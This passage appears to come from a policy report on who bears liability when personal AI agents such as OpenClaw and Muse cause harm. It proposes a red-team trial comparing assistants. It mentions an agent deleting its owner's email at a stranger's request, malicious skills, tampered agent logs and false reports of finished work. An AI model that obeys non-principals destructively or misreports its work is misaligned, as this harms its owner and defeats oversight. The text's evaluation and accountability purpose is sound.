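Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault when an agent destroyed its owner's email at someone else's request. They list five possibilities: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access, and the company that trained the model. The agent can't pay compensation, which leaves four parties who might owe it in a case involving OpenClaw. If a malicious skill were involved, its author would be a fifth, and may be anonymous. An injured Muse user would at least know where to complain.

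A user who knows where to complain may still not be compensated. That would depend on Meta's terms, a court or an insurer, and a user who approved the harmful action may get nothing. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026 and doesn't require the victim to prove that the maker was negligent. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably includes a copy downloaded from the OpenClaw Foundation. A company that sells a product containing OpenClaw would not be exempt.

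The directive covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed personal data. It generally doesn't cover lost privacy or purely financial loss, so a user whose agent sent a private email to the wrong person would need another legal claim, whichever assistant they used. For many everyday mistakes, the choice between OpenClaw and Muse may therefore affect the customer service a user gets more than their legal rights.

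Assigning responsibility for an agent's actions also depends on records. OpenClaw keeps its history on the user's machine, where the user can inspect it, but Pirch and colleagues were able to tamper with its logs. Muse's users can read a record of its actions but have to trust Meta to keep it complete. A copy held by a third party, which neither the agent nor its maker could alter, would help settle disputes about either product.

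A hosting company could offer OpenClaw users much of what Meta offers. It could turn on the sandbox, allow only skills it has reviewed, install updates, and promise in its contract to pay for certain losses. It would need insurance, and the insurer would want to know how often the model and the harness fail.

### Testing OpenClaw against Muse and dots

A decisive test would compare four assistants: Muse, dots, OpenClaw as people download it, and OpenClaw as a careful host would set it up with OpenShell. Several hundred people with no technical training would use them for the same errands for a month, with fake accounts and money. An independent team would attack all four, spending equal time adapting its methods to each. Li and colleagues chose attacks because they had already worked on OpenClaw, and the team should avoid doing the same.

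The researchers would count leaked data, lost money, unauthorised messages and false reports of finished work. They would also count completed errands, because an assistant that refuses everything is safe but useless, and record how often people approved something they should have refused. Running the hosted OpenClaw on the same model as dots would separate the harness's effect from the model's. Meta and OpenAI would have to grant permission and access, and might do so more readily for a public testing body than for a competitor.

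If the hosted OpenClaw did about as well as Muse and dots, security would be a reason to buy from a responsible company, but not necessarily from one that makes the model. If dots were clearly safer with the same model, OpenAI's integration would be the reason. All four might also fail too often to be trusted with a bank account, so the researchers should agree beforehand on an acceptable rate of serious harm, such as one case per thousand users a year. A month-long trial with a few hundred people couldn't confirm a rate that low, but it could rule out an assistant whose rate was far higher.
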